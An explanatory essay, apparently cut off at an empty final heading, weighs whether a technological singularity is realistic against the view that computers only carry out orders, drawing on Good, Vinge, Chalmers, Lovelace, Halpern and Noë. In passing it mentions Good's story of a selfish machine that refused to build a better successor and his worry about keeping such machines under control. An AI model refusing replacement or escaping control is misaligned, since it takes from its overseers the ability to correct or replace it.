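# Is the technological singularity a realistic prospect, or do machines only carry out commands?

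## What the singularity means and what the dispute is about

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become able to design machines more capable than themselves, and successive designs quickly take machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Some mathematicians, inventors and philosophers have thought it likely, and several have predicted when it will happen. Others regard it as a fantasy. Some of these critics argue that a computer is a tool that carries out orders. Others argue that people would first have to create something as complex as a living thing, which nobody knows how to do.

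### One word, several meanings

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the term "singularity" to mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to human history in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later wrote down. According to *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the modern term in a 1983 opinion article. Writers have since used the term for at least three different ideas.

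The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the term "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Chalmers dates to 1965, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would more likely than not build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

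Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, adopted Good's runaway but emphasized what people could know about it. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) explains the reasoning with a chess computer. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level, and in the same way nobody can forecast what a mind much better than their own will do. Vinge thought that such a mind might be a computer, but also a large network together with its users, people with very close links to machines, or people improved through biology. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

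The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, uses the word more broadly, for a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. His evidence is a trend. He estimates that the rate at which people replace their basic technical approaches doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He has kept to the forecast. In a lecture that MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports, he said that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and their intelligence will grow a millionfold. (In the version that *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, it is a billionfold.)

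Even a sceptic can accept a singularity in something like this broad sense. Alva Noë, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, denies that any machine so far is smart. Yet in *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2014), he wrote that people reached the singularity long ago, in the sense that clothing, writing and the abacus have each made them more capable and changed what they are. He rejects a narrower version, which he describes in *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'* (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2015) as the point at which machines smarter than us can make machines smarter than themselves. That is Good's explosion, so Noë and Good disagree about the same event.

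Mixing these ideas causes trouble because their strong forms conflict. Yudkowsky points out that extending today's smooth curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, who held that we can't predict what happens beyond that point. It also contradicts Good's followers, who expect the curve to bend sharply upwards once faster minds do the designing. From here on, "singularity" means the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to far-above-human machine intelligence through machines designing better machines.

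That definition doesn't require anything to become infinite. The infinite version comes from adding what Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose that chip designers need two years of working time to double the speed of their chips, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). At each doubling, the speed is 4/(4 − *t*) times the starting speed, where *t* is the number of years elapsed, and this formula goes to infinity as *t* approaches 4. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. By contrast, a quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every decade, is finite at every date, as Kurzweil says of his own curves.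 Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinite case, but replies that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, which would leave room for a very large rise.

The more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI would improve: AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop will probably be automated first, and it has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. If better software alone could keep progress accelerating, an explosion could begin on existing hardware. Otherwise, it would have to wait for new chips or new factories.

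### Babbage's engines

The opposing idea, that a machine carries out orders, goes back to the nineteenth century. In 1821 the English mathematician Charles Babbage was checking tables that human clerks had calculated when he exclaimed, according to the Whipple Museum, "I wish to God these calculations had been executed by steam." He spent much of his life designing machines to do such calculations.

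His Difference Engine was built to tabulate polynomials (expressions such as *x*² + 3*x* + 1). It used the method of finite differences, which, as Computer History Museum's *How it Works* explains, replaces multiplication with repeated addition. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7. Each gap is 2 more than the last, so the next gap is 9 and the next square is 16 + 9 = 25. Gear wheels can repeat these additions indefinitely. In the notes to Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, the translator, Ada Lovelace, expresses everything the Difference Engine can do in one short equation. The engine tabulates functions whose seventh difference is zero, which means polynomials of degree six at most.

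Babbage never finished a Difference Engine. According to Computer History Museum's *The Engines*, the 1830 design called for some 25,000 parts. He completed about a seventh of the machine, fell out with his engineer, and lost his government funding in 1842. The principle seems to have been sound. The Science Museum built Difference Engine No. 2 to a later Babbage design, and the Science Museum Group dates its main part to 1991 and its printer to 2002. Based on that project, Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes with some confidence that the engine would have worked in Babbage's day.

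The Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage conceived in 1834, was a design for a general-purpose, programmable machine. It had a "Store" for numbers and a "Mill" to operate on them, roughly the memory and processor of a modern computer, and it took its instructions from punched cards like those that control the pattern in a Jacquard loom. In an 1888 paper, *The Analytical Engine*, his son Henry described the machine as "the slave of the mathematician carrying out his orders". The mathematician has to settle every step beforehand. In Henry's example, working out (*ab* + *c*)*d* takes three cards for the operations (multiply, add, multiply) and fourteen more to move numbers in and out of the Store and the Mill and on to the printer.

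The user might not know in advance the answer or the course a calculation would take, because the engine could repeat steps and choose between them according to its intermediate results. But Henry Babbage states that when, say, a subtraction unexpectedly passes zero, a bell rings and the engine stops, unless the mathematician has foreseen the case and provided for it.

When Lovelace objected that a computer originates nothing and does only what we know how to order it to perform, she was describing a machine that had not been built, Babbage's Analytical Engine. Only a trial piece existed when Babbage died in 1871, according to the Science Museum Group's *Babbage's Analytical Engine, 1834-1871. (Trial model)*. Seven years later, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science recommended against building the rest. Babbage's son Henry built part of the Mill and its printer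 and used them to compute multiples of π, according to Fourmilab, an online archive on the engine, but nobody has ever built the whole machine.

### Programs, trained systems and AI agents

Babbage's cards amount to a hand-written program, in which a person works out the operations and the machine performs them. Much software still works this way. To filter junk mail, for example, a programmer can write rules, such as one that blocks any message containing a certain phrase, and anyone who reads the program can find the rule that blocked a given message.

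A trained system is made differently. The programmer writes a general formula with many adjustable numbers, often billions, and a learning procedure that sets them. The procedure runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the desired one, shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. At the end the filter catches junk mail, though nobody has written a rule about phrases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in this way to predict the next fragment of a text, and further training steers them towards useful answers. People still choose the examples and decide what counts as an error, but they do not write the numbers that the behaviour depends on, and they often cannot tell from those numbers why the system produced one answer and not another.

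An AI agent is a trained system, usually a language model, running in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way of running code. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and feeds back the result. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. The goal comes from a user or designer, so the word "agent" here does not imply that the system has needs or goals that arise from within itself.

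As of October 2026, the leading AI systems are trained, and people use them as chatbots and as agents. They converse in ordinary language, write and correct software, work through difficult mathematics, and as agents can run for hours on a single task. Developers also use them to help build new AI systems. People still supply the hardware and electricity, and no AI system maintains itself the way even a single cell does.

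### The sceptical argument, step by step

Noë's essays contain most of the case against the singularity in a few paragraphs. Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered no questions, in his view. People played *Jeopardy!* with it, much as they tell the time with a clock that does not itself know what time it is. An amoeba, by contrast, seeks food and makes itself, and Noë says that he will start worrying when IBM has built something with an amoeba's agency and awareness. Newer AI has not changed his mind. Computers "don't actually do anything", writes Noë, in *Rage against the machine*, and he includes computing among the things they don't do. Set out in steps, and a little more bluntly than he puts it, the argument is this:

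1. Machines only respond to commands.
2. So they cannot set about improving themselves.
3. A singularity would therefore need something life-like, which people would have to make from scratch.
4. Nobody can make such a thing.
5. So to expect a singularity is overreach.

Even if machines only carry out commands, that alone does not rule out a singularity. A person can still give the command "design a faster chip" or "find a better way of training this model". If the machine can carry it out, improvement goes ahead, and it hardly matters that the machine did not start the work by itself. The sceptic also has to claim that nobody can give such an order effectively, perhaps because people can only order what they already know how to do. That claim could be false even if every computer is a tool.

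Conversely, "only responds to commands" may turn out to be a poor description of a trained system, whose behaviour nobody wrote down. This would not show that the system can do useful research on AI, let alone that it has needs like an amoeba's.

Whether a machine must be life-like is a separate question. Good's mechanism requires skill at designing machines and includes nothing about needs, metabolism or awareness. Chalmers, for the purposes of his argument, measures intelligence entirely by a system's outputs, and he observes that apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not the system was truly conscious or intelligent. On that reading, the explosion could happen even if Noë is right that only humans really do anything, and the singularity would be no less likely if nobody ever built an amoeba. Not every believer would accept this answer. Vinge insisted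 that a machine of Good's kind would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If Vinge is right, the sceptic's third step is stronger than Chalmers's definition allows.

The claim that "nobody can make such a thing" also needs a time frame. Noë says that nobody has done it yet, and that he would reconsider if someone made an artificial amoeba. This supports the charge that people who expect a singularity soon are overreaching. It is a much weaker objection to the view of someone like Chalmers, who wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

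The looseness also helps the sceptics. The tool view (that computers do nothing themselves and people do things with them) and the life-first view (that a singularity requires first creating something with the self-maintaining complexity of a living thing) are separate arguments for the same conclusion, so a believer has to defeat both. The conclusion could be right even if both arguments fail, because even lively machines could get stuck. In Vinge's own account of how the singularity might never arrive, hardware progress levels off because people cannot automate the increasingly complex design work it depends on, leaving the world with very powerful computers and no way to push them further.

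## The case that capable machines could improve themselves

Vinge suggested that the singularity might never happen if people failed to automate the design of better hardware. Those who expect a singularity think somebody will succeed, because they regard design as a form of thinking and expect machines to become good at it.

### Good's argument

Good reasoned that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines. As Chalmers spells out, if people designed the first such machine, and it can design a better machine than any that people can design, then it can design one better than itself. The new machine can do the same, and so on.

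Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His reasoning seems to hold as far as the second machine, provided that people can build the first. But for the improvement to continue, the second machine must be a better designer than the machine that built it, not just better than people, and nothing in Good's definition guarantees that a more intelligent machine will be.

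In an earlier version of his argument, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that once a machine is "good enough", it can "be put to work designing an even better machine". The chain of improvements he described could therefore begin with an order to the first machine. Good also attached a condition that people often leave out when they quote him. In the fuller quotation in *Technological Singularity*, the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

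Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to guess at the principles behind later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design those.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it goes wrong. He uses three labels. "AI", in his special sense, is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average person. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He then argues:

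1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these loose timeframes because they make the premises easier to defend and the conclusion would still matter a great deal.

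Each line also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. The argument still makes a substantive claim, because a lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater. If nobody is able to build AI+, the extension premise is false.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the article, and Chalmers replied to them in 2012. By his count, about seven contributors were wholehearted sceptics, but only three of them engaged with his premises in detail. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since IQ scores and human culture were improving anyway. Chalmers answered that this objection overlooks the time frame. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in three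 centuries, which might amount to AI+ but falls well short of the gap between a mouse and a person.

### Why expect human-level AI at all?

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The emulation argument starts from the claim that the human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as every other organ appears to be. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. Chalmers expects that people will be able to emulate the brain, because our understanding of biological machines keeps growing and he sees no limit to it. An emulation that behaves like a person would count as AI, so he concludes that there will be AI unless something prevents it.

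Philosophers have rejected each part of this. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more than machines. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thinking. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind.

Chalmers thinks all of these objections fail, but he also points out that most of them would not undermine his conclusion even if they were correct. Penrose, for example, believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. If it does, engineers could perhaps build an artificial system that relies on the same processes, and the argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. Searle and Block deny that the emulation would truly understand anything, but not that it would behave as a person does, and the argument depends only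 on its behaviour.

The remaining view is that something nonphysical steers the brain and that nobody can emulate or build it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, but he does not consider the matter entirely settled while so little is known about consciousness.

Several of the 2012 commentators thought Chalmers had left out something essential to human intelligence. Awret (2012), the symposium's guest editor, reports in *Introduction*, a guide to the symposium, that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield holds that the brain is not computational, and that the AI researcher Francis Heylighen holds that a brain is inseparable from its immediate environment. Chalmers replied that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, designers can supply them, either by building a robot that lives among other intelligent systems or by simulating the surroundings along with the brain. This would take more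 computing power, but he sees no difference in principle.

Another critic, Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers replied that by 2100 people would more than likely be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for whatever else matters in the brain's structure, and one more for the body and its environment. He admitted that these are rough guesses. They make the equivalence premise hard to refute, but they don't support predictions of a singularity by 2045.

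The logician Selmer Bringsjord objected on more technical grounds that ordinary AI could never produce AI++. Theorists sort machines into classes by which problems they can solve in principle, and a machine in the class of ordinary computers can never compute what only a more powerful class can. Chalmers replied that intelligence, as people normally understand it, does not depend on the class. If human brains belong with ordinary computers, then mice, apes, average people and Einstein are all in the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of it.

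### What evolution shows

The evolutionary argument is simpler. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight or any intelligence to start from. Designers have both, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster.

Chalmers notes that one could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed an enormously complex history that nobody can reproduce, a huge amount of luck, or help from something nonmechanical. He rewords the first step to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who believes in divine help or outrageous luck has to deny that step.

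The possibility of luck is a harder objection than it first looked because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out, intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if it evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, that planet's inhabitants may look at their own history and wrongly conclude that the process was easy. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Intelligence that evolved separately from ours, as in octopuses, is better evidence because our existence does not depend on it. Awret reports that Shulman and Bostrom used such cases, together with some contested probability theory, to defend the argument against this objection.

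Chalmers largely accepted their analysis. He still thinks the evolutionary argument is worth taking seriously, but he now relies mainly on the emulation argument to support the equivalence premise, since one sound argument is enough.

### From human level to beyond it

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the standard way of producing human-level intelligence today, isn't obviously extendible because, as Chalmers notes, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Programming is different, since almost every program can be improved in some way. Machine learning also looks extendible, because a developer can improve the learning procedure or continue the training. Artificial evolution, in which a computer varies a population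 of programs and keeps the most successful, can also run for longer or use a better algorithm.

If AI comes from an extendible method, the step to AI+ is nearly automatic, but brain emulation is not clearly extendible either. Once a copy of a brain is good enough, making it more accurate adds no intelligence. So the method Chalmers mainly relies on for the equivalence premise does not by itself support the extension premise. To support that premise, he argues that emulated brains would help people find another method. Researchers could run them on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, and learn from them how thinking works. This is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument that is unnecessary if human-level AI comes instead from machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems.

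A critic could also say that human intelligence is already at a peak of what is possible, or that people can make something as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Chalmers finds neither idea very likely, and it would be a strange coincidence if people's ability to create intelligence stopped exactly at their own level.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small, finite extension is enough to get from AI to AI+. Beyond that, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods rather than keep extending a single one.

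### The proportionality thesis

That expectation is the amplification premise. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's argument lacked a reason to think that each machine will be a better designer than its maker, and this thesis provides one.

A small example shows how much depends on it. Suppose that people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and that the best machine they can design scores 110. If the thesis is true, a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than people can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than anything people can design, so the next machine scores 121. The one after that scores about 133, and the climb continues. Now suppose that the extra intelligence brings no extra skill at design. The machine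 that scores 110 can then design nothing above 110 itself. People have created AI+, and the explosion ends there. (In a less extreme case, each generation adds something, but the gains shrink.)

The same series of machines can also show steady growth on one scale of intelligence and a slowdown on another. Chalmers therefore requires a scale that fits our ordinary sense of intelligence, on which some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundredfold, would count as superintelligence. He needs the thesis to hold for only one type of machine, as long as that type keeps improving for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

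McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains approaches a limit. This is mathematically correct, but Chalmers had ruled out such a series by definition, because he required each machine to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. That leaves open whether people or machines could keep building successors that meet the definition.

In support of the thesis, Chalmers observes that fairly small differences in ability between people can lead to very large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but Turing's computer was not more intelligent than Turing, so it is weak evidence that a more intelligent designer can make a mind that surpasses its own by a wider margin.

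Chalmers also answers the worry that improvement by small steps might get stuck, like a climber on top of a foothill, where every direction leads down. He replies that designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many routes upwards, and that a designer, unlike evolution, can see a promising region some distance away and leap to it.

Even if designs stopped improving, machines might still become more capable by running faster and in greater numbers. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Such a being could be far beyond us, perhaps as far as a human is beyond a dog, even if its thoughts were no better than a physicist's. This would bring about most of what people hope for or fear from a singularity, although the proportionality thesis would still fail.

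A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested a good test of the argument. A superteacher would be someone whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one. Good's argument has the same form, so its form alone cannot make it convincing. Chalmers suggests that the teaching version fails because nobody knows how to train a superteacher, and because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers. Human brains have limits that no amount of instruction removes. A believer in the singularity can reply that machine designers may change the brain itself, while teachers cannot. This difference is real, but it still has to be shown that it is large enough for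 Good's argument to succeed.

In 2012 Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis. He said the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. According to Awret's summary, though, one of the commentators, Igor Aleksander, suggested that gains in design ability might diminish. The philosopher David Thorstad has since challenged the thesis directly.

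### An explosion without "intelligence"

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, in people or in machines. If they are right, a scale like the one above measures nothing. Chalmers therefore restates the argument in terms of two narrower capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. His example is programming ability. H is a capacity we care about that rises with G, such as skill at a particular kind of reasoning.

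The restated argument can be made exact by defining *G*(*x*) as the amount of the capacity that a system *x* has, and *G*′(*x*) as the largest amount that any system created by *x* could have. The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that people can create a system with more *G* than they have, so *G*′(people) is greater than *G*(people). The second is that if one system in the series has more *G* than another by some factor, its *G*′ is greater by at least the same factor. The second assumption is the proportionality thesis applied to one ability.

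Suppose that people build a machine with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1. The machine is then at least δ times as good as people at creating such machines, so it can build a successor with at least δ times its own G. The *n*th machine has at least δ*ⁿ* times the human G. If δ is 1.1, G reaches a hundred times the human level within 49 generations.

H can grow more slowly than G, as long as any level of H goes along with some sufficiently high level of G. If a hundredfold rise in reasoning skill (H) needed a thousandfold rise in programming ability (G), the same machines would reach that level of reasoning after 73 generations.

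This version makes it easier to see what a singularity would bring. The capacity to do science might well rise with programming ability, but the capacity to be happy probably would not, although machines might become better at creating happy systems. The restatement also weakens the philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection that human concerns will distort any measure of intelligence people devise. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

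### What kind of machine the argument needs

Because Chalmers measures intelligence by outputs alone, the argument does not require a machine to be conscious. Greenfield thought that understanding was the missing ingredient. Chalmers replied that the argument would still hold if intelligence were defined as understanding, since a system that understands more might create systems that understand more still. To refute the argument, someone who denies that machines understand anything would also have to show that this lack of understanding makes them worse at designing other machines.

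Chalmers notes that the series could also begin with a system far below human level overall, if it could improve itself or design significantly better systems that could do the same. The series would then pass through AI and AI+ without people having to build either directly.

Humans are still the clearest case of a system able to create something more intelligent than itself, and Chalmers says it is not obvious that anything less intelligent than humans has this ability. He gives as a candidate the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber believed that it was well on the way to an intelligence explosion. In 2012 Chalmers was unconvinced, because the working versions lagged so far behind the theory.

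Chalmers is more doubtful about machines that have no goals of their own. In discussing how to keep a singularity safe, he considers AI systems that only answer questions or carry out specified tasks. He doubts that such systems are feasible at the highest levels, and he says any intelligence explosion involving them would be limited. His reasons are that they would lack some human capacities and that the best path to intelligence may be through general intelligence. This is more a suspicion than an argument, but it means that Chalmers does not straightforwardly support the view that obedient tools could reach a singularity by improving themselves.

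### What could prevent it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds. One kind, structural obstacles, would prevent any useful capacity from amplifying itself. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, people might be unable to make anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish, with each improvement leading to a smaller one. He considers diminishing returns the most serious of these, but thinks a nearby upper limit is unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it only recently.

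An intelligence explosion would be of little interest if the abilities that improved did not bring other important abilities with them. Machines might become better and better at programming while making no progress in science, politics or war. Chalmers calls whether such "correlation obstacles" exist a substantive open question. He suspects that enough abilities would rise together, partly because a machine that is superb at programming but bad at chemistry might still be able to write a program that is good at chemistry.

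Chalmers's manifestation obstacles are defeaters, cases in which the ability exists but nobody uses it. Some come from circumstances, such as a disaster or an energy shortage. Chalmers acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+. Other defeaters involve motive, since people might stop wanting to build AI+ or governments might forbid it.

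In 2010, David Chalmers thought the most serious obstacles to a singularity were manifestation obstacles, which keep a capacity from being used. Of these, he thought motives were the most likely to stop a singularity. He discussed the prospect with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who generally agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first.

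The machines might have motives too. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered the possibility that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and he later retold a story about a machine that refused to do so. According to Chalmers, a single AI+ that did want a more capable successor could be enough to restart the process, unless other AI+ systems could already stop it.

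A machine with no motives would not refuse to build a successor, but it would not start on one unless a person told it to. In Chalmers's terms, this is an obstacle only if nobody who has such a machine wants a better one.

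## The case that computers are tools that carry out orders

Chalmers treated a machine with no motives as one possibility among several, but on the tool view, every computer is such a machine. When a computer appears to calculate, play or converse, on this view, a person is doing these things with it. Ada Lovelace wrote the best-known statement of this view, although her own position was more careful than that sentence suggests when quoted alone.

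### Lovelace and the Bernoulli numbers

Lovelace wrote in the last of her notes to Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch* (1843) that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow mathematical reasoning but could not anticipate truths that people had not yet found.

Her main example was the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many branches of mathematics. Mathematicians define them through an infinite series, which a machine limited to arithmetic cannot use directly. Lovelace therefore begins with algebra. She writes down a product of two series that must equal 1 whatever the value of *x*. Since the answer contains no *x*, the terms in *x*, in *x*² and so on must each cancel out, and the cancellations give equations that link each Bernoulli number to the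 earlier ones. In her numbering, which uses only odd labels, the first three equations are:

- 0 = −1/6 + B₁
- 0 = −3/10 + 2B₁ + B₃
- 0 = −5/14 + 3B₁ + 5B₃ + B₅

The first gives B₁ = 1/6. Putting that into the second gives B₃ = 3/10 − 1/3 = −1/30, and the third then gives B₅ = 1/42.

A person has to find these equations before the engine can start. After that, the engine only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. Twenty-five operation cards are enough for the whole sequence, because the engine repeats a group of them for each new number. A few cards order a subtraction only to test whether the current number is complete, and the engine takes one of two courses depending on the result.

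An order can therefore be very short compared with the work that follows from it. Lovelace also stressed that nobody needs to have worked out the answer beforehand, as long as somebody knows the series of operations. Her example was the Moon, whose irregular motion astronomers described with about 295 calculated coefficients. Their different calculations agreed completely on only 101 of these, and for 14 they disagreed even about the sign. She thought the engine would remove the most common source of such errors.

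People who quote Lovelace's sentence usually leave out the warning just before it, that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing and then undervalue it when they find they have exaggerated. In an earlier note, she suggested that people could invent arbitrary mathematical laws, set the engine to work on them, and get results they might not otherwise have thought of, though she doubted this would be much more than a philosophical amusement. She also expected that rewriting mathematics in a form the engine could use would shed new light on mathematics itself. She thought the engine might even compose elaborate music if somebody could express the relations between musical notes in suitable rules.

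Lovelace's objection is thus narrower than the claim that computers never produce anything new. She accepted that the engine could produce new results, but did not think it could find the method, for instance by noticing that the terms in *x* must cancel. She also did not regard this limit as fixed. She described the engine's powers as extending exactly as far as people's knowledge of mathematical analysis, so the same machine can do more as people learn to give it better orders.

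### "Only" and "all"

Mark Halpern built a modern defence of Lovelace on this last point. Writing in The American Scholar in 2020, he took her sentence to mean both that a computer can do *only* what we know how to order it to do and that it can do *all* that we know how to order. Most earlier writers had concentrated on "only". Halpern thinks "all" explains why computers keep achieving things that look like thought while critics like him still deny that they think. In his view, the achievements show that people have become better at devising algorithms, procedures made of steps simple enough for anyone to carry out. The computer gets through billions of these steps quickly and cheaply, but it is running human thought that programmers have "canned".

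Surprise does not impress him as evidence of anything more. If a magician promises to make an elephant disappear, the audience is surprised when it vanishes. They would also be surprised if he drew back the curtain and the elephant were still there. A surprising output, on this view, tells us about the onlooker's expectations and not about whether the machine thinks. (Turing had relied on surprise in his reply to Lovelace.)

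Halpern applies the same reasoning to military robots. A designer can put so many layers of processing between what a robot detects and what it does that even the designer cannot foresee how it will behave. Observers then believe that the robot is making the decision. Halpern thinks the real choice is between having the designer decide beforehand, calmly and with time for testing, and having an operator decide on the spot, with better knowledge of the circumstances but perhaps in a panic.

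That seems right about who should take the blame. But it offers little comfort to anyone worried about runaway machines, because Halpern accepts that a robot carrying out orders may do something its programmer didn't foresee and would be horrified by.

Machine learning is harder to reconcile with Halpern's reading. He describes a programmer who supplies thousands of pictures and a general goal, and gets a program that recognises cats without anyone having told it how. The program might even rely on a stray pixel in the corner of the pictures. Halpern replies that once investigators work out what such programs do internally, people will see them as just more software. That may be so, but the programmer in his example knew how to order a search for a way to recognise cats, not how to order the recognition itself. If that counts as "what we know how to order", the phrase covers much more than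 it did for Lovelace, whose engine needed someone to supply the method.

### Noë on doing and thinking

Noë illustrates his version of the tool view with a clock. Its hands move by themselves, but their position counts as three o'clock only because people have a practice of reading clocks. In the same way, the words that Watson produced counted as answers only because people had set up a quiz. In his 2014 essay, which New Hampshire Public Radio carried, Noë makes the same argument about information, saying that machines have none and that people use them to process it. He credits people with Watson's pseudo-intelligence, which he calls their own intelligence, genuine and entirely novel.

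Comparing Watson to a clock does not settle much by itself. Watson responded to clues that its designers had never seen, and no clock does anything like that, so the two may not be alike in the way that matters. The comparison needs an account of what thinking is, which Noë gives in his 2024 essay for the magazine Aeon.

He argues that thinking starts with disturbance. Something is always bothering people, and this makes them stop, reorient themselves and do things differently. His main example is the piano. The instrument determines which notes and harmonies are possible, and a learner has to adapt fingers, feet and posture to it. A learner who submitted completely would become a player piano, an extension of the machine. Nobody submits completely, and pianists make music out of their struggle with the instrument.

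Language works the same way, according to Noë. Speakers constantly ask each other what they mean, object to a choice of words and demand a better one, which changes the language. Arguing about the rules is as much a part of using language as following them. A system that only followed the rules would have just the outward form of language, and he thinks this is all large language models have. Computers, he writes, "don't have concerns of their own, and they make no new games".

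Noë accepts that people are recyclers too, and that nobody creates from nothing. He cites the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who noticed that the painter does not invent painting. But Noë denies that people become painters or speakers by training on large amounts of data. Learning a language means learning to negotiate, flirt, pray and pretend, and people resist what they learn even as they take it in.

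Noë blames Alan Turing for making the opposite view look plausible. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He presented the typing as a way to stop tones of voice from giving the players away, but Noë thinks its more important effect is to let the machine play at all. A computer, in Turing's mathematical model, manipulates symbols from a finite alphabet according to rules about their physical form. Typed text fits this description, but live speech does not, since it depends on breath, movement and a shared situation.

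Turing's other substitution, on this account, was to treat games as closed systems with fixed rules and an agreed score. But real games also test the players, and a child at a chess tournament may be sick with nerves. Halpern similarly argues that Deep Blue never played chess, because the game tests people's memory, concentration and ability to sit still for hours, none of which is hard for a computer.

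This argument has some force as a claim about minds, because passing for a person in typed conversation may prove less than Turing thought. It has much less force against a singularity, because the relevant work already takes the thin form that Noë complains about. A chip design is a file, a learning procedure is code, and the test results for both are numbers. Making a circuit run faster doesn't require feeling anything. Noë's better objection would be that research also involves disputing the problem itself, as when a scientist decides that a test measures the wrong thing or that a whole field is asking the wrong question.

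### Three claims that come apart

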